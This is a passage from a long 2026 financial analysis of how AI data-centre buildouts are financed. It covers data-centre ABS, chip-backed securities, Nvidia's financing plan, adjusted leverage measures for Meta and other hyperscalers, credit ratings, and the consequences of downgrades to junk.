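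Cloud Capital's $520 million ABS of July 2026, by contrast, depends on one data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, with one hyperscale tenant that pays $65.1 million a year in rent and covers the running costs, according to KBRA. At an interest rate of 6 percent, the rent would cover the interest about twice over. Fitch, Morningstar DBRS and KBRA all rated the single tranche AAA, according to IREI's *Cloud Capital launches new data center ABS master trust*. Moody's gave DataBank's A-2 notes a provisional A3, six notches lower. The agencies evidently consider one very strong tenant safer than 1,757 customers on short contracts. That is reasonable as long as the tenant stays strong, but investors in Cloud Capital's notes have little other protection if it weakens.

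### How large the market is

Vantage Data Centers sold the first data-centre ABS in 2018, and Blackstone followed with the first data-centre CMBS in 2021, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Combined annual sales rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $11.4 billion in 2024 and about $26 billion in 2025, according to CREFC.

World Finance cites a *New York Times* figure for 2025 of 27 deals worth $13.3 billion, which covers only ABS. CREFC's ABS figure for that year is about $15 billion. The two sources nearly agree about 2024, so the smaller count for 2025 probably misses some deals from the end of the year.

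Reuters' *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025) gives a much larger figure, $82 billion, from Bank of America. This is the amount of debt outstanding rather than one year's sales, and it covers all digital infrastructure, including assets such as mobile-phone masts and fibre networks. Data centres backed 63 percent of it, or about $52 billion. Reuters calls these securities ABS, but the $52 billion probably includes CMBS too, because companies sold only about $37 billion of data-centre ABS from 2021 to 2025, according to CREFC, and very little before that.

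Callahan cites a Barclays estimate of $61 billion in outstanding data-centre ABS and CMBS for 2026, up from $4 billion in 2020. Hepp's August table gives a similar figure of roughly $60 billion. S&P's October total of $105.3 billion is larger because it covers every kind of data-centre debt the agency tracks in North America. Only 26.4 percent of that total, or about $28 billion, is ABS, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026).

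Growth may have slowed in 2026. Sales of data-centre ABS had passed $10 billion by 26 August, according to GlobalCapital's *Data center ABS may not be easy as first thought* (2026). Unless the total was well above $10 billion, ABS were selling at about the same pace as in 2025. QTS was also preparing a $1.47 billion deal that month and began asking selected investors about the price weeks in advance. This is unusual and suggests that QTS expected weak demand. Callahan mentions a Barclays scenario in which the market reaches $180 billion by the end of 2028. The market would have to triple in about two and a half years, and many of the tenants would be the same.

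### Securities backed by computing power

Buildings account for only about a third of a data centre's cost, so financial firms also want to securitise the rent from the chips. The Apollo-led vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic already divides its debt into tranches, but it depends on one customer and sold the tranches to a small group of institutions. In a broader market, securities would pool the rent from chips leased to many customers.

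So far, loans on AI chips have entered the ABS market only in small amounts, mixed with loans on other equipment. Jeong Seung-pil's *GPU 대출까지 묶어 판다* (2026), an article for the Korean outlet iNews24, describes two deals by American equipment lenders. Wingspire sold $407 million of ABS in September, with chip loans making up about 20 percent of the collateral. Stonebriar was preparing an $869 million deal in October, with about 15 percent in chip loans and the rest in loans on equipment such as oil and gas machinery, factory machinery and corporate jets. Together, the two deals include only about $210 million of chip loans. The asset manager Conning considered the deals less risky than a pool of chip loans alone, partly because the collateral was so varied. The calculation above supports that view, since a slump in AI would not by itself stop an oil company from paying for its equipment.

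On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion over time for customers who need its chips. The $500 billion is a target. The firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, and nobody has committed the money. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, spoke of creating "a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute". According to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), much of the money is likely to come through securitisation, which would spread the risk among insurers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds.

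In a post defending the plan, Nvidia says it may support the chips' resale value for up to 25 percent of a project. If it gave the full amount on all $500 billion, it would be promising $125 billion. It will probably promise much less, because it intends to offer support only in some cases. The 25 percent limit is also far below Broadcom's support for Anthropic's chips, which covers all of the senior debt.

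Nvidia argues that the plan answers complaints about circular financing, because outside investors will provide the money and judge each project for themselves. This is partly right. Investors who could lose most of their money have good reason to check whether a customer can pay, but less reason to check what the chips will be worth later, because Nvidia would share that risk. Nvidia's support would also carry the same wrong-way risk as its promise to CoreWeave.

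The rating agency KBRA says in *AI Compute Infrastructure* that credit quality depends less on the hardware than on how long the income from it will last. KBRA examines how much revenue customers have already contracted to pay, how far the deal depends on a few of them, and whether another company could take over if the operator failed. It also looks at power costs, the need to replace old hardware, and how quickly the borrower repays. In research from June 2026, KBRA adds that the main question after the first contract ends is whether customers will still pay an attractive price for the chips, not whether the chips still work.

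These tests make it hard to structure a chip-backed security like the usual data-centre ABS, which repays no principal for five years or more. Chips may have lost most of their value by then, so a chip security would need to repay most of its principal during the first contracts, as the better chip loans do. Lambda, a specialist compute provider, obtained a Baa1 rating from Moody's for a $1.0 billion chip loan in October 2026. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that contracts with two investment-grade customers support the loan.

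Pooling many such loans would protect investors if one customer failed because it lost business to a rival, but much less if customers in general needed fewer chips. Axios points out that these deals rest on the assumption that no AI lab will find a vastly more efficient way to build its models. If one did and others copied it, rents could fall for every chip in the pool at once, and having ten different customers would protect senior investors much less than they might expect.

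## How to measure a cloud company's leverage

Most of the debt described so far relies on a few large cloud companies, either directly or through their leases and guarantees. Its safety therefore depends on their leverage, or how much they owe relative to what they earn. For Meta in autumn 2026, this ratio could be from just below zero to above six, depending on which of its promises count as debt.

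### Three common measures

Lenders usually start by dividing debt by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the cost of a building or machine over its useful life, and amortisation does the same for assets such as patents. A company with $20 billion of debt and $10 billion of EBITDA has leverage of 2. It could repay its debt from two years of EBITDA if it paid no interest or tax and replaced nothing that wore out.

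The last condition is much less realistic for chips than for most other assets. Suppose two companies each have $20 billion of debt and $10 billion of EBITDA. One owns $40 billion of cable ducts that last 40 years, so it spends about $1 billion a year on replacements. The other owns $40 billion of chips that last five years, so it spends $8 billion. The first has $9 billion a year left for its lenders and the tax authorities, and the second has $2 billion. Both report leverage of 2, but the first company's debt is 2.2 times what it has left each year, and the second's is 10 times.

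EBITDA also makes owning chips look better than renting them. The fee for rented computing power is an operating cost, so it reduces EBITDA. If the company buys the same chips, the cost appears as depreciation, which EBITDA excludes.

Net debt is borrowings minus cash and securities that the company could quickly sell. At the end of June 2026, Meta had $90.3 billion of cash and securities and $83.7 billion of long-term debt, so on this measure its net debt was negative $6.6 billion (Meta, 2026). But a company may already need its cash for something other than repaying debt. In October a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a privacy case, with interest at 15 percent a year. Meta is appealing, and may have to post a bond or other collateral in the meantime (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*).

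Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, so it accounts for the cost of replacing chips. Meta's was $43.6 billion for all of 2025, but only $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third, when capital spending reached $34.9 billion (Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026)).

This measure does not separate spending on replacement from spending on expansion, so a company that stopped expanding would look very healthy for a few years, until its chips wore out together. It also makes leasing look better than building. A company that builds a $10 billion data centre loses $10 billion of free cash flow during construction, while one that leases the same building loses almost nothing until the rent starts.

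### The adjusted formula

A fuller measure adds the promises that ordinary debt figures leave out:

adjusted leverage = (borrowings + recorded leases + present value of uncommenced leases + likely cost of guarantees − cash) ÷ EBITDA

Recorded leases are those that have begun. The formula discounts the rent on leases that have not begun, because a dollar due in 2040 is a smaller burden than a dollar due now. The expected cost of a guarantee is the chance that the company will have to pay, multiplied by the average payment if it does.

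An analyst who counts an ordinary operating lease as debt should also add its rent back to EBITDA. Under US rules that rent is an operating cost and has already reduced EBITDA, so without the adjustment the same lease would worsen the ratio of debt to EBITDA twice. Moody's avoids most of this problem by counting leases as debt and rent as part of interest expense.

### Meta's leverage, one item at a time

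At the end of September 2026, Meta had about $80.9 billion of long-term debt and $355.7 billion of data-centre and energy-facility leases that had not yet begun, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese report on its quarterly filing. The calculation below uses Meta's June cash figure of $90.3 billion. The September figure was probably a little lower, because Meta spent more than it took in over the summer.

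The other inputs are estimates:

- **EBITDA: $110 billion a year.** Operating income in the third quarter was $22.9 billion before a $9.9 billion legal charge, or about $92 billion a year. That is too low for EBITDA because it comes after depreciation. Operating cash flow was $32.8 billion, or $131 billion a year. That is probably too high, because it does not deduct the pay that employees receive in shares. The estimate is roughly halfway between them.
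- **Recorded leases: $30 billion.** This is an assumption, but an error of $10 billion would change the ratio by less than 0.1.
- **Uncommenced leases: $205 billion.** The leases begin between 2026 and 2036 and last up to 30 years. If Meta pays the rent in equal amounts over 15 years, starting after two years, it pays about $23.7 billion a year. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the present value is 23.7 × (1/1.06³ + 1/1.06⁴ + … + 1/1.06¹⁷) ≈ $205 billion.
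- **Guarantees: $4 billion.** Meta's guarantees on its Hyperion and El Paso campuses start at about $41 billion in total. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Meta leaves and the sites are then worth half the guaranteed amount. The likely cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $41 billion ≈ $4 billion.

| Item | Amount | Running total | Total divided by EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt | $81 billion | $81 billion | 0.7 |
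| Recorded leases | $30 billion | $111 billion | 1.0 |
| Uncommenced leases, discounted | $205 billion | $316 billion | 2.9 |
| Likely cost of guarantees | $4 billion | $320 billion | 2.9 |
| Cash and securities | −$90 billion | $230 billion | 2.1 |

Long-term debt minus cash would give a ratio of about −0.1. The adjusted ratio is 2.1, and leases that have been signed but have not yet started account for nearly all of the difference.

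The result depends heavily on when the rent falls due. If Meta paid it over ten years starting after one year, the ratio would be 2.5. If it paid over 20 years starting after three, the ratio would be 1.8. The choice of EBITDA figure matters as much, since $131 billion gives a ratio of 1.8 and $92 billion gives 2.5. Treating the whole New Mexico penalty as money already spent would add 0.2 to the ratio.

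The $4 billion for guarantees probably understates what the two campuses will cost Meta. If Meta stays, it will owe rent for renewal periods that are not included in its $355.7 billion of uncommenced leases. At Hyperion alone, that rent would add about $24 billion to Meta's liability when the leases begin. A cautious analyst might therefore count the full $41 billion to cover the cost whether Meta stays or leaves, which would raise the ratio to 2.4.

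The formula is also harsh because it counts the rent on data centres that have not opened, but none of the money they will earn. If Meta's EBITDA grew by half without further borrowing, the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.4. The figure of 2.1 is best understood as Meta's leverage if the new sites add nothing to its earnings. It is useful to a lender as a stress test, but it is not a forecast of Meta's leverage.

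According to the *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note in its accounts, Meta had $182.9 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of March. That figure has nearly doubled since. On the same discounting assumptions, six months of new leases added about 0.9 to the ratio, so an analyst who used March's figure in October would have missed almost half of Meta's adjusted leverage.

### Why the published totals differ

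Published totals for the whole group range from less than $1 trillion to more than $4 trillion, mostly because they differ in what they count and when.

Moody's total of $969 billion covers all future lease payments at the five hyperscalers, including leases on property other than data centres. It consists of $202 billion for operating leases that have begun, $105 billion for finance leases (which resemble purchases on credit), and $662 billion for leases that have not yet begun. A later Moody's count, reported by Webull, was about $1.2 trillion at six companies, including more than $820 billion for data centres not yet in use.

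Morgan Stanley also counts purchase commitments, which are agreements to buy things such as chips, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve counts guarantees as well.

| Source | Total | What it counts | Companies | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $969 billion | Leases, including $662 billion uncommenced | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | End of 2025 |
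| Morgan Stanley | $2.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion of uncommenced leases and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments | The same five for leases, plus Broadcom and Nvidia for purchases | Published August 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Over $1 trillion of uncommenced leases and over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | All seven | Mid-2026 |

The three sources are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. The rise in leases that have not yet started, from $662 billion to more than $1 trillion, probably reflects six months of new contracts, since Meta's alone grew by $96 billion between March and June. The Fed's other category is larger than Morgan Stanley's partly because it includes guarantees, which the Fed counts at their maximum possible cost.

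The Bank of England's total, which includes debt, is just over $4 trillion. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the seven companies' debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. Adding that to the Fed's total gives at least $3.8 trillion, so the two central banks seem to be describing roughly the same obligations. A figure of about $675 billion attributed to S&P is close to Moody's $662 billion, but the two agencies may not be counting the same things.

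Moody's and the Fed do not discount future payments, so their totals overstate the burden compared with ordinary debt. Moody's calculated that the $662 billion was 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt, and noted that the discounted share would be lower. If the rent were spread over time as in the Meta example, the share would still be about 65 percent.

Totals for a single company can mislead in the same way. 金融界 puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion in October, up from about $700 billion in July. The October figure appears to combine $355.7 billion of leases, $454.5 billion of purchase commitments and up to $14.7 billion of cloud services that Meta may not have to buy. The July figure matches the leases and purchase commitments at the end of June plus about $68 billion of leases signed in July, which *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* by Arkolith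 reports separately. Comparing October's total with June's instead of July's would therefore exaggerate the growth.

Even the largest totals may be incomplete. S&P believes the biggest technology companies probably have more AI-linked liabilities than are currently known, though its lead analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings in October (Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said the agency may miss obligations in the financing of data centres and smaller AI firms. S&P has not estimated the missing amount, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

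### S&P's review of six hyperscalers

On 3 September 2026 S&P published a review of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, which it expects to invest a combined total of more than $7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. S&P projects each company's debt and similar commitments as a multiple of EBITDA and compares it with the level at which it might lower the company's rating. The commitments include leases and agreements to buy electricity, so the multiples are not directly comparable with the 2.1 calculated for Meta.

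The limits vary widely because a higher rating allows less debt. Microsoft, which has the top rating of AAA, can owe only about one year of EBITDA before its rating comes under threat. Oracle, at BBB-, can owe 4.5 years' worth, according to Toby Nangle's *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026) in the *Financial Times*. But a one-notch cut would make Oracle's bonds junk, while Microsoft's would still be among the safest in the world.

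A high limit also leaves a company more exposed to disappointing earnings. A company with a limit of 1, EBITDA of $200 billion and debt of $180 billion could borrow $20 billion more before reaching its limit. So could a company with a limit of 4.5, EBITDA of $40 billion and debt of $160 billion. The first would also reach its limit if its EBITDA fell by $20 billion, but the second would reach it after a fall of only about $4.4 billion, because each dollar of EBITDA it loses lowers its maximum debt by $4.50.

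Alphabet is by far the furthest below the leverage limit for its rating, AA+. Amazon is on course to exceed the limit for its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings rise faster or its investment slows. Exceeding the limit would not automatically lead to a downgrade, because a committee decides each rating and can consider other circumstances. Nangle thinks Amazon could tolerate a cut to the high single-A range.

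S&P cannot check whether the six companies' AI investments will pay off, so these projections assume that they will. Its analysts usually see confidential information, but they write that the companies "don't quantify their returns on investment on AI". The returns may be hard to calculate, or the companies may prefer to keep them private. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published a week earlier, says that in S&P's models, revenue generally accelerates and growth in capital spending slows from 2028. S&P expects all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

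S&P's assumption about future earnings affects its leverage forecasts more than any detail of lease accounting. If a company's EBITDA in 2028 is 20 percent below S&P's projection, its leverage will be 25 percent higher than projected, even if it borrows as much as S&P expected. A forecast that leverage will stay within its limit therefore largely assumes that AI will be profitable, and gives little independent evidence that it will be.

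According to Bao Yilong's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, a second account of the review, S&P also warns that the financing links between these companies could cause them to suffer losses at the same time if demand falls sharply. The formula's guarantee term understates this danger because it counts only the expected loss. A 20 percent chance of losing $20 billion adds only $4 billion to the numerator, but if the loss happens, the company will lose the full $20 billion, probably while its EBITDA is also falling.

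### Do purchase commitments belong in leverage?

The Meta calculation leaves out $454.5 billion of purchase commitments that Meta generally cannot cancel on its own. They cover computing power from other cloud companies, electricity, and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses. Adding them in full would raise the ratio from 2.1 to 6.2.

The main argument for leaving purchase commitments out of Meta's leverage is that Meta has not yet received what it has promised to pay for. A borrower has already received the lender's money and must repay it whatever happens, but a company that has ordered servers owes nothing if the supplier never delivers them. If the servers do arrive, the company can use or resell them, so counting the bill but not the servers makes it look poorer than it is.

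Adding purchase commitments to debt can also count the same money twice. Much of what Meta has agreed to buy is capital spending that analysts already expect. If an analyst adds the contracts to today's debt and then forecasts that Meta will borrow to pay for the equipment, the ratio includes the equipment's cost both as a commitment and as a loan.

Axios makes a related argument, comparing leases to a family's agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers. A bank considering the family for a loan would not treat that agreement like a mortgage. The comparison is fair for a small commitment, but Meta's leases that have not yet started are more than four times its long-term debt, and a lender would probably ask about a commitment that large.

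The opposing argument is that payments on a contract Meta cannot cancel will leave less cash for its lenders in a bad year. Moody's adds that leasing reduces a company's flexibility, because it cannot sell a leased data centre or use it as collateral for a new loan. Much of this rent will also go towards repaying existing debt. If analysts leave the lease out of the tenant's leverage because the landlord has the debt, and treat the landlord's debt as safe because of the tenant, neither assessment captures the full risk.

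KBRA's August 2026 report, *AI Credit*, covers the same seven companies as the Fed. KBRA finds that six of them have leverage below 1.5 when recorded leases count as debt, which is consistent with the ratio of 1.0 at that stage of the Meta calculation. Because commitments are "not economically uniform", KBRA recommends analysing three groups separately: fixed and debt-like obligations, operating and capacity commitments, and contingent support such as guarantees.

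KBRA's approach is sensible, but a lender still has to decide how much of each group to count. It could reasonably count what the company would lose if it no longer wanted the capacity. For a bond, that is the whole debt. For a lease the company cannot end, it is the rent minus what a subtenant would pay. For a lease the company can end, it is the rent up to the exit date plus any penalty or guarantee payment. For servers, it is the price minus their resale value.

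Some commitments would count for very little. Meta has promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over five years, but it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. This protection carries wrong-way risk, because in a slump the provider would find few other customers and Meta might have to pay nearly the full amount.

| Share of purchase commitments that Meta would lose | Adjusted leverage |
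|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| A quarter | 3.1 |
| Half | 4.2 |
| All | 6.2 |

The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that everything Meta has ordered would be worthless. The first row is too generous because unwanted computing power and electricity would be hard to resell at full price in a slump. About a quarter seems more reasonable for a stress test, though nobody outside Meta knows the contracts well enough to be confident.

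When a company's commitments fall due matters as well as their total. About $121.4 billion of Meta's purchase commitments falls due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier. That is more than 90 percent of its third-quarter operating cash flow, annualised, although some of the payments, such as electricity bills, are running costs that will already be deducted from operating cash flow. Meta could pay by borrowing, cutting other investment or selling shares, and it plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment. But it has much less freedom to cut spending in 2027 than its low debt suggests.

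## What credit ratings mean and what a downgrade sets off

On 30 October 2026 S&P changed the outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative. *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending boom* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Meta's leverage could exceed the limit for its AA- rating as early as 2027, mainly because it leases so much data-centre capacity. Meta kept its rating, so the change cost it little. A downgrade can cost a borrower much more, because many contracts, insurance regulations and bond indices refer to the rating.

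### What a rating is

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt in full and on time. Ratings rank borrowers instead of giving each one a probability of default, but past defaults give a rough guide. The risk of default rises more with each step down towards the bottom of the scale. In S&P's long-run records, about 1.5 percent of companies rated BBB defaulted within five years, compared with about 7 percent of those rated BB and about one in six of those rated B.

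S&P and Fitch divide investment grade into ten steps, or notches, from AAA through AA+, AA and so on down to BBB-. Moody's labels the same ten steps Aaa to Baa3. At S&P, a negative outlook means at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, usually within two years for an investment-grade company. Agencies also issue a more urgent warning, which S&P calls CreditWatch, when they expect to decide on a rating within about three months.

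A rating does not predict a bond's price. SpaceX sold 30-year bonds at about 99 cents on the dollar on 23 June 2026, and four weeks later buyers were offering just under 90 cents, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Investors who bought at the original price and sold at the lower one lost about a tenth of their money, even though no agency had changed its rating.

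Before a committee votes on a company's rating, analysts usually meet its managers and forecast its cash flow and debt. A large new debt may not affect the rating if the forecast already includes it. In October SpaceX agreed to lease about $40 billion of Nvidia chips from a vehicle managed by Apollo. Fitch left SpaceX's BBB+ rating unchanged because the agency's forecast already included that computing capacity, according to Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease*.

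### Who pays for ratings

The borrower usually pays the agency that rates its debt, which gives the agency a reason to rate generously. This incentive is strongest in securitisation, where a few banks and sponsors bring many deals and can choose which agencies to hire. The incentive contributed to the agencies' failures in rating mortgage securities before 2008.

Charging investors instead of issuers would not fully solve the problem, because an insurer that needs less capital for a highly rated bond also benefits from a generous rating. However, agencies have a reputation to protect, and an inaccurate rating on a company as prominent as Meta would damage it more than an inaccurate rating on an obscure private loan.

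Critics thought the agencies rated SpaceX too generously in June. Moody's gave it Baa1, the same rating as Starbucks and Lowe's, according to Herald Business. SpaceX had made an operating loss of $1.9 billion in the first quarter. The rating was easier to defend by the end of September, when Fitch counted $89.9 billion of cash and securities against $38 billion of debt. But one customer supplied 35 percent of SpaceX's revenue, a serious weakness that a large cash balance can hide for a while.

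### Why one company can have several ratings

An issuer rating covers a company's general ability to pay its debts, while an issue rating covers a single bond or loan and so also depends on the collateral and the order of repayment. In spring 2026 S&P rated CoreWeave B+ but its new unsecured notes only B, according to AllMind AI's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed*. The notes rank behind secured loans such as DDTL 4.0, which is investment grade.

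How much a strong company's support raises a deal's rating depends on the terms of that support. Google promised to support the rent at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, but the site's bonds were still rated Ba2 and BB, both junk, according to Quinn Emanuel. Meta's guarantee for Hyperion is much broader, and that project's notes were rated A+.

Two investments with the same rating can also lose very different amounts if they default. A company that defaults usually still has a business or property, so its bondholders often recover about 40 cents on the dollar, but a thin tranche can lose everything once losses reach it. Moody's tries to allow for this by rating expected loss, which combines the chance of default with the likely size of the loss. S&P's ratings put more emphasis on the chance of default. An insurer that buys a BBB tranche instead of a BBB corporate bond may therefore be taking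 more risk than the matching ratings suggest.

### The current ratings

The table gives the latest ratings and outlooks reported in 2026. The outlooks for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon come from Moody's in February and may have changed since.

| Company | Ratings | Outlook | Notches S&P would have to cut to reach junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA at S&P, Aaa at Moody's | Stable at Moody's (February) | 10 |
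| Alphabet | AA+ at S&P, Aa2 at Moody's | Stable at Moody's (February) | 9 |
| Amazon | AA at S&P, A1 at Moody's, AA- at Fitch | Positive at Moody's (February) | 8 |
| Meta | AA- at S&P, Aa3 at Moody's | Negative at S&P (October) | 7 |
| SpaceX | BBB at S&P, Baa1 at Moody's, BBB+ at Fitch | Stable at all three (June) | 2 |
| Oracle | BBB- at S&P, Baa2 at Moody's, BBB at Fitch | Stable at S&P (July) and Fitch (November), negative at Moody's (November) | 1 |
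| CoreWeave | B+ at S&P | Positive at S&P (spring) | Already junk |

SpaceX's ratings come from Reuters' *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. GlobalCapital's July table swaps S&P's and Fitch's ratings for the company, probably by mistake. Moody's and Fitch left Oracle's ratings unchanged on 2 November, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) and *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026).

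The four strongest companies could each lose several notches and remain investment grade. S&P's negative outlook on Meta means it may cut the company's rating from AA- to A+, which would still be six notches above junk. Only SpaceX and Oracle are close to junk status, where most of the serious consequences of a downgrade begin.

The AI labs may soon have credit ratings too. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers were pressing both labs in September to win investment-grade ratings quickly. Such ratings would let the labs borrow from many more insurers and bond funds, but losing them later would be costly.

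### What a downgrade costs the borrower

Some bonds have a coupon step-up, a clause that raises the interest rate if the borrower falls to junk. A common version adds 0.25 percentage points for each notch below investment grade at each of two agencies, up to a total of 2 points. Suppose a company has $40 billion of such bonds, and Moody's and S&P both cut it from the lowest investment-grade rating to the highest junk rating:

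extra interest = $40 billion × (0.25% + 0.25%) = $200 million a year

If both agencies cut it by two more notches, the extra interest would rise to $600 million a year. A large cloud company could pay either amount. The clause also makes forced selling less likely, because investors receive some compensation for keeping the bond. Borrowers as strong as Microsoft rarely need to offer step-ups, so they matter mainly to companies whose ratings are already close to junk.

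Collateral calls are more dangerous because the money is due at once. Derivatives contracts often require a company to hand over cash or safe securities if its rating falls, and power suppliers and landlords may ask for deposits or bank guarantees. If the company in the example had to post $3 billion in cash within days, that would be 15 times the annual cost of the first step-up. It might eventually get the money back, but it could not use it in the meantime.

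Such terms hastened the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. In November 2001 S&P cut Enron's rating to BBB-, which was still investment grade, and the cut made a $690 million note repayable within weeks. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Accounting fraud had already ruined the company, but the clause left it less time to try to raise cash or sell itself.

A downgrade also makes new borrowing more expensive. If $10 billion of a company's debt falls due and the replacement costs one percentage point more, its annual interest bill rises by $100 million. If the company only needs to replace old debt, its interest costs rise gradually. They rise sooner if it is spending more cash than it earns, as S&P expects every hyperscaler to do in 2027, because it also pays the higher rate on the extra money it borrows.

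### How a downgrade reaches investors

American insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. These capital charges are set by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators agree on common standards. Before 2021, the basic charge for a life insurer was about 1.3 percent of the value of any BBB bond and 4.6 percent for any BB bond. A downgrade from BBB to BB therefore raised the charge on $1 billion of bonds from about $13 million to $46 million.

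The NAIC has since given each notch its own charge. For $1 billion of bonds, a cut from BBB- to BB+ now raises the basic charge from $21.7 million to $31.5 million. That increase is less than a third of the old one, so a life insurer has much less reason to sell when the downgrade happens. But many states still limit how much junk a life insurer can own, and property insurers generally have to value junk bonds at market price if that is below cost, so a cut to junk can make them report a loss they could previously ignore.

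Index rules are more abrupt. Bloomberg's US corporate bond index uses the middle rating when Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rate a bond, so the bond leaves the index only when at least two of them rate it junk. Funds that track the index then sell around the end of the month. Many actively managed funds can keep the bonds of a fallen angel (a borrower downgraded from investment grade to junk) for months or indefinitely.

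Other investors have to buy the bonds these funds sell. The American junk-bond market is worth about $1.5 trillion, several times less than the investment-grade market, and many junk funds limit how much they hold in one company. A $1 billion fallen angel barely affects them, but a very large one may have to offer a much higher yield to attract enough buyers, just as Amazon had to offer more when investors reached their limits.

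A tenant's downgrade can also lower the ratings of vehicles that depend on its rent. If S&P cut Meta to A+, it would probably cut Hyperion's notes from A+ to A. Even if life insurers owned all $27.3 billion of the notes, their basic capital charge would rise by only about $43 million. A downgrade would matter much more for a tenant rated close to junk. The notes for Oracle's Michigan campus depend on Oracle's rent, so an Oracle downgrade to junk could affect both its own bonds and billions of dollars of notes that an investor might have bought to diversify.

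### Do insurers really sell in a hurry?

*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011), by Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad, looks for forced selling in insurers' trades from 2001 to 2005. It examines which insurers sold bonds that had fallen to junk. At the time, insurers owned more than a third of investment-grade corporate bonds in the United States, and regulators required them to report their trades.

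Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell. The economists then used the finances of each bond's owners to estimate the pressure to sell it. Bonds with high expected pressure fell in price after the downgrade and later recovered part of the loss. The recovery is the most important part of the evidence, because a fall caused only by the bad news in the downgrade would not be expected to reverse. The effect was larger when insurers as a group were in difficulty and other buyers were short of money.

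Brent Ambrose, Kelly Cai and Jean Helwege reported more reassuring results in *Forced Selling of Fallen Angels* (2008) and *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (2012). They found that insurers traded more around a downgrade but sold only a small part of their holdings. To separate the effect of selling from that of news, they looked at the company's shares. Bad news about a company should hurt both its shares and its bonds, whereas insurers' capital rules give nobody a reason to sell the shares. After allowing for news this way, they found little sign that forced selling had depressed bond prices.

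The two sets of results can be reconciled. Most insurers can wait to sell, so the average fallen angel may be little affected. The damage is concentrated in bonds whose owners are short of capital, especially when potential buyers are too. Many corporate bonds also trade only occasionally, so a temporary fall of a few percent is hard to detect in an average.

Both studies need some adjustment to apply to AI debt. Ellul and colleagues' results probably overstate the pressure on life insurers to sell, because the old capital rules gave them a stronger reason to do so than today's do. But few fallen angels of those years were nearly as large as a hyperscaler would be, and an AI slump could weaken the insurers, funds and banks that would otherwise buy the bonds. The reassuring average would therefore be a poor guide to a hyperscaler's downgrade to junk during an AI slump.

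### General Motors and Ford in 2005

The closest precedent for a very large fallen angel is S&P's downgrade of the American carmakers General Motors (GM) and Ford on 5 May 2005. S&P cut GM from BBB- to BB and Ford from BBB- to BB+. Both were among the world's largest corporate borrowers. GM owed about $290 billion and Ford about $160 billion, mostly through their finance arms, which lent to car buyers and dealers.

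Investors had plenty of warning. GM had announced in March that it expected a large loss, and its bonds had already fallen in price. In January the bank Lehman Brothers, which then ran the main American bond indices, had said that from July it would use the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Until then it had used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings, so the change made it harder for a single agency's downgrade to remove a company from an index.

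The downgrades still disturbed the market. In *Liquidity Risk and Correlation Risk*, Viral Acharya, Stephen Schaefer and Yili Zhang found that investors tried to sell more GM and Ford bonds than dealers, the firms that buy and resell bonds, could comfortably hold. At the same time, credit default swap prices for companies in every industry began to move much more closely with those of GM and Ford. This link was strongest around the downgrades and then faded quickly. They attribute much of this link to the strain on dealers, who had less capacity to trade other companies' debt while they held so many of the carmakers' bonds.

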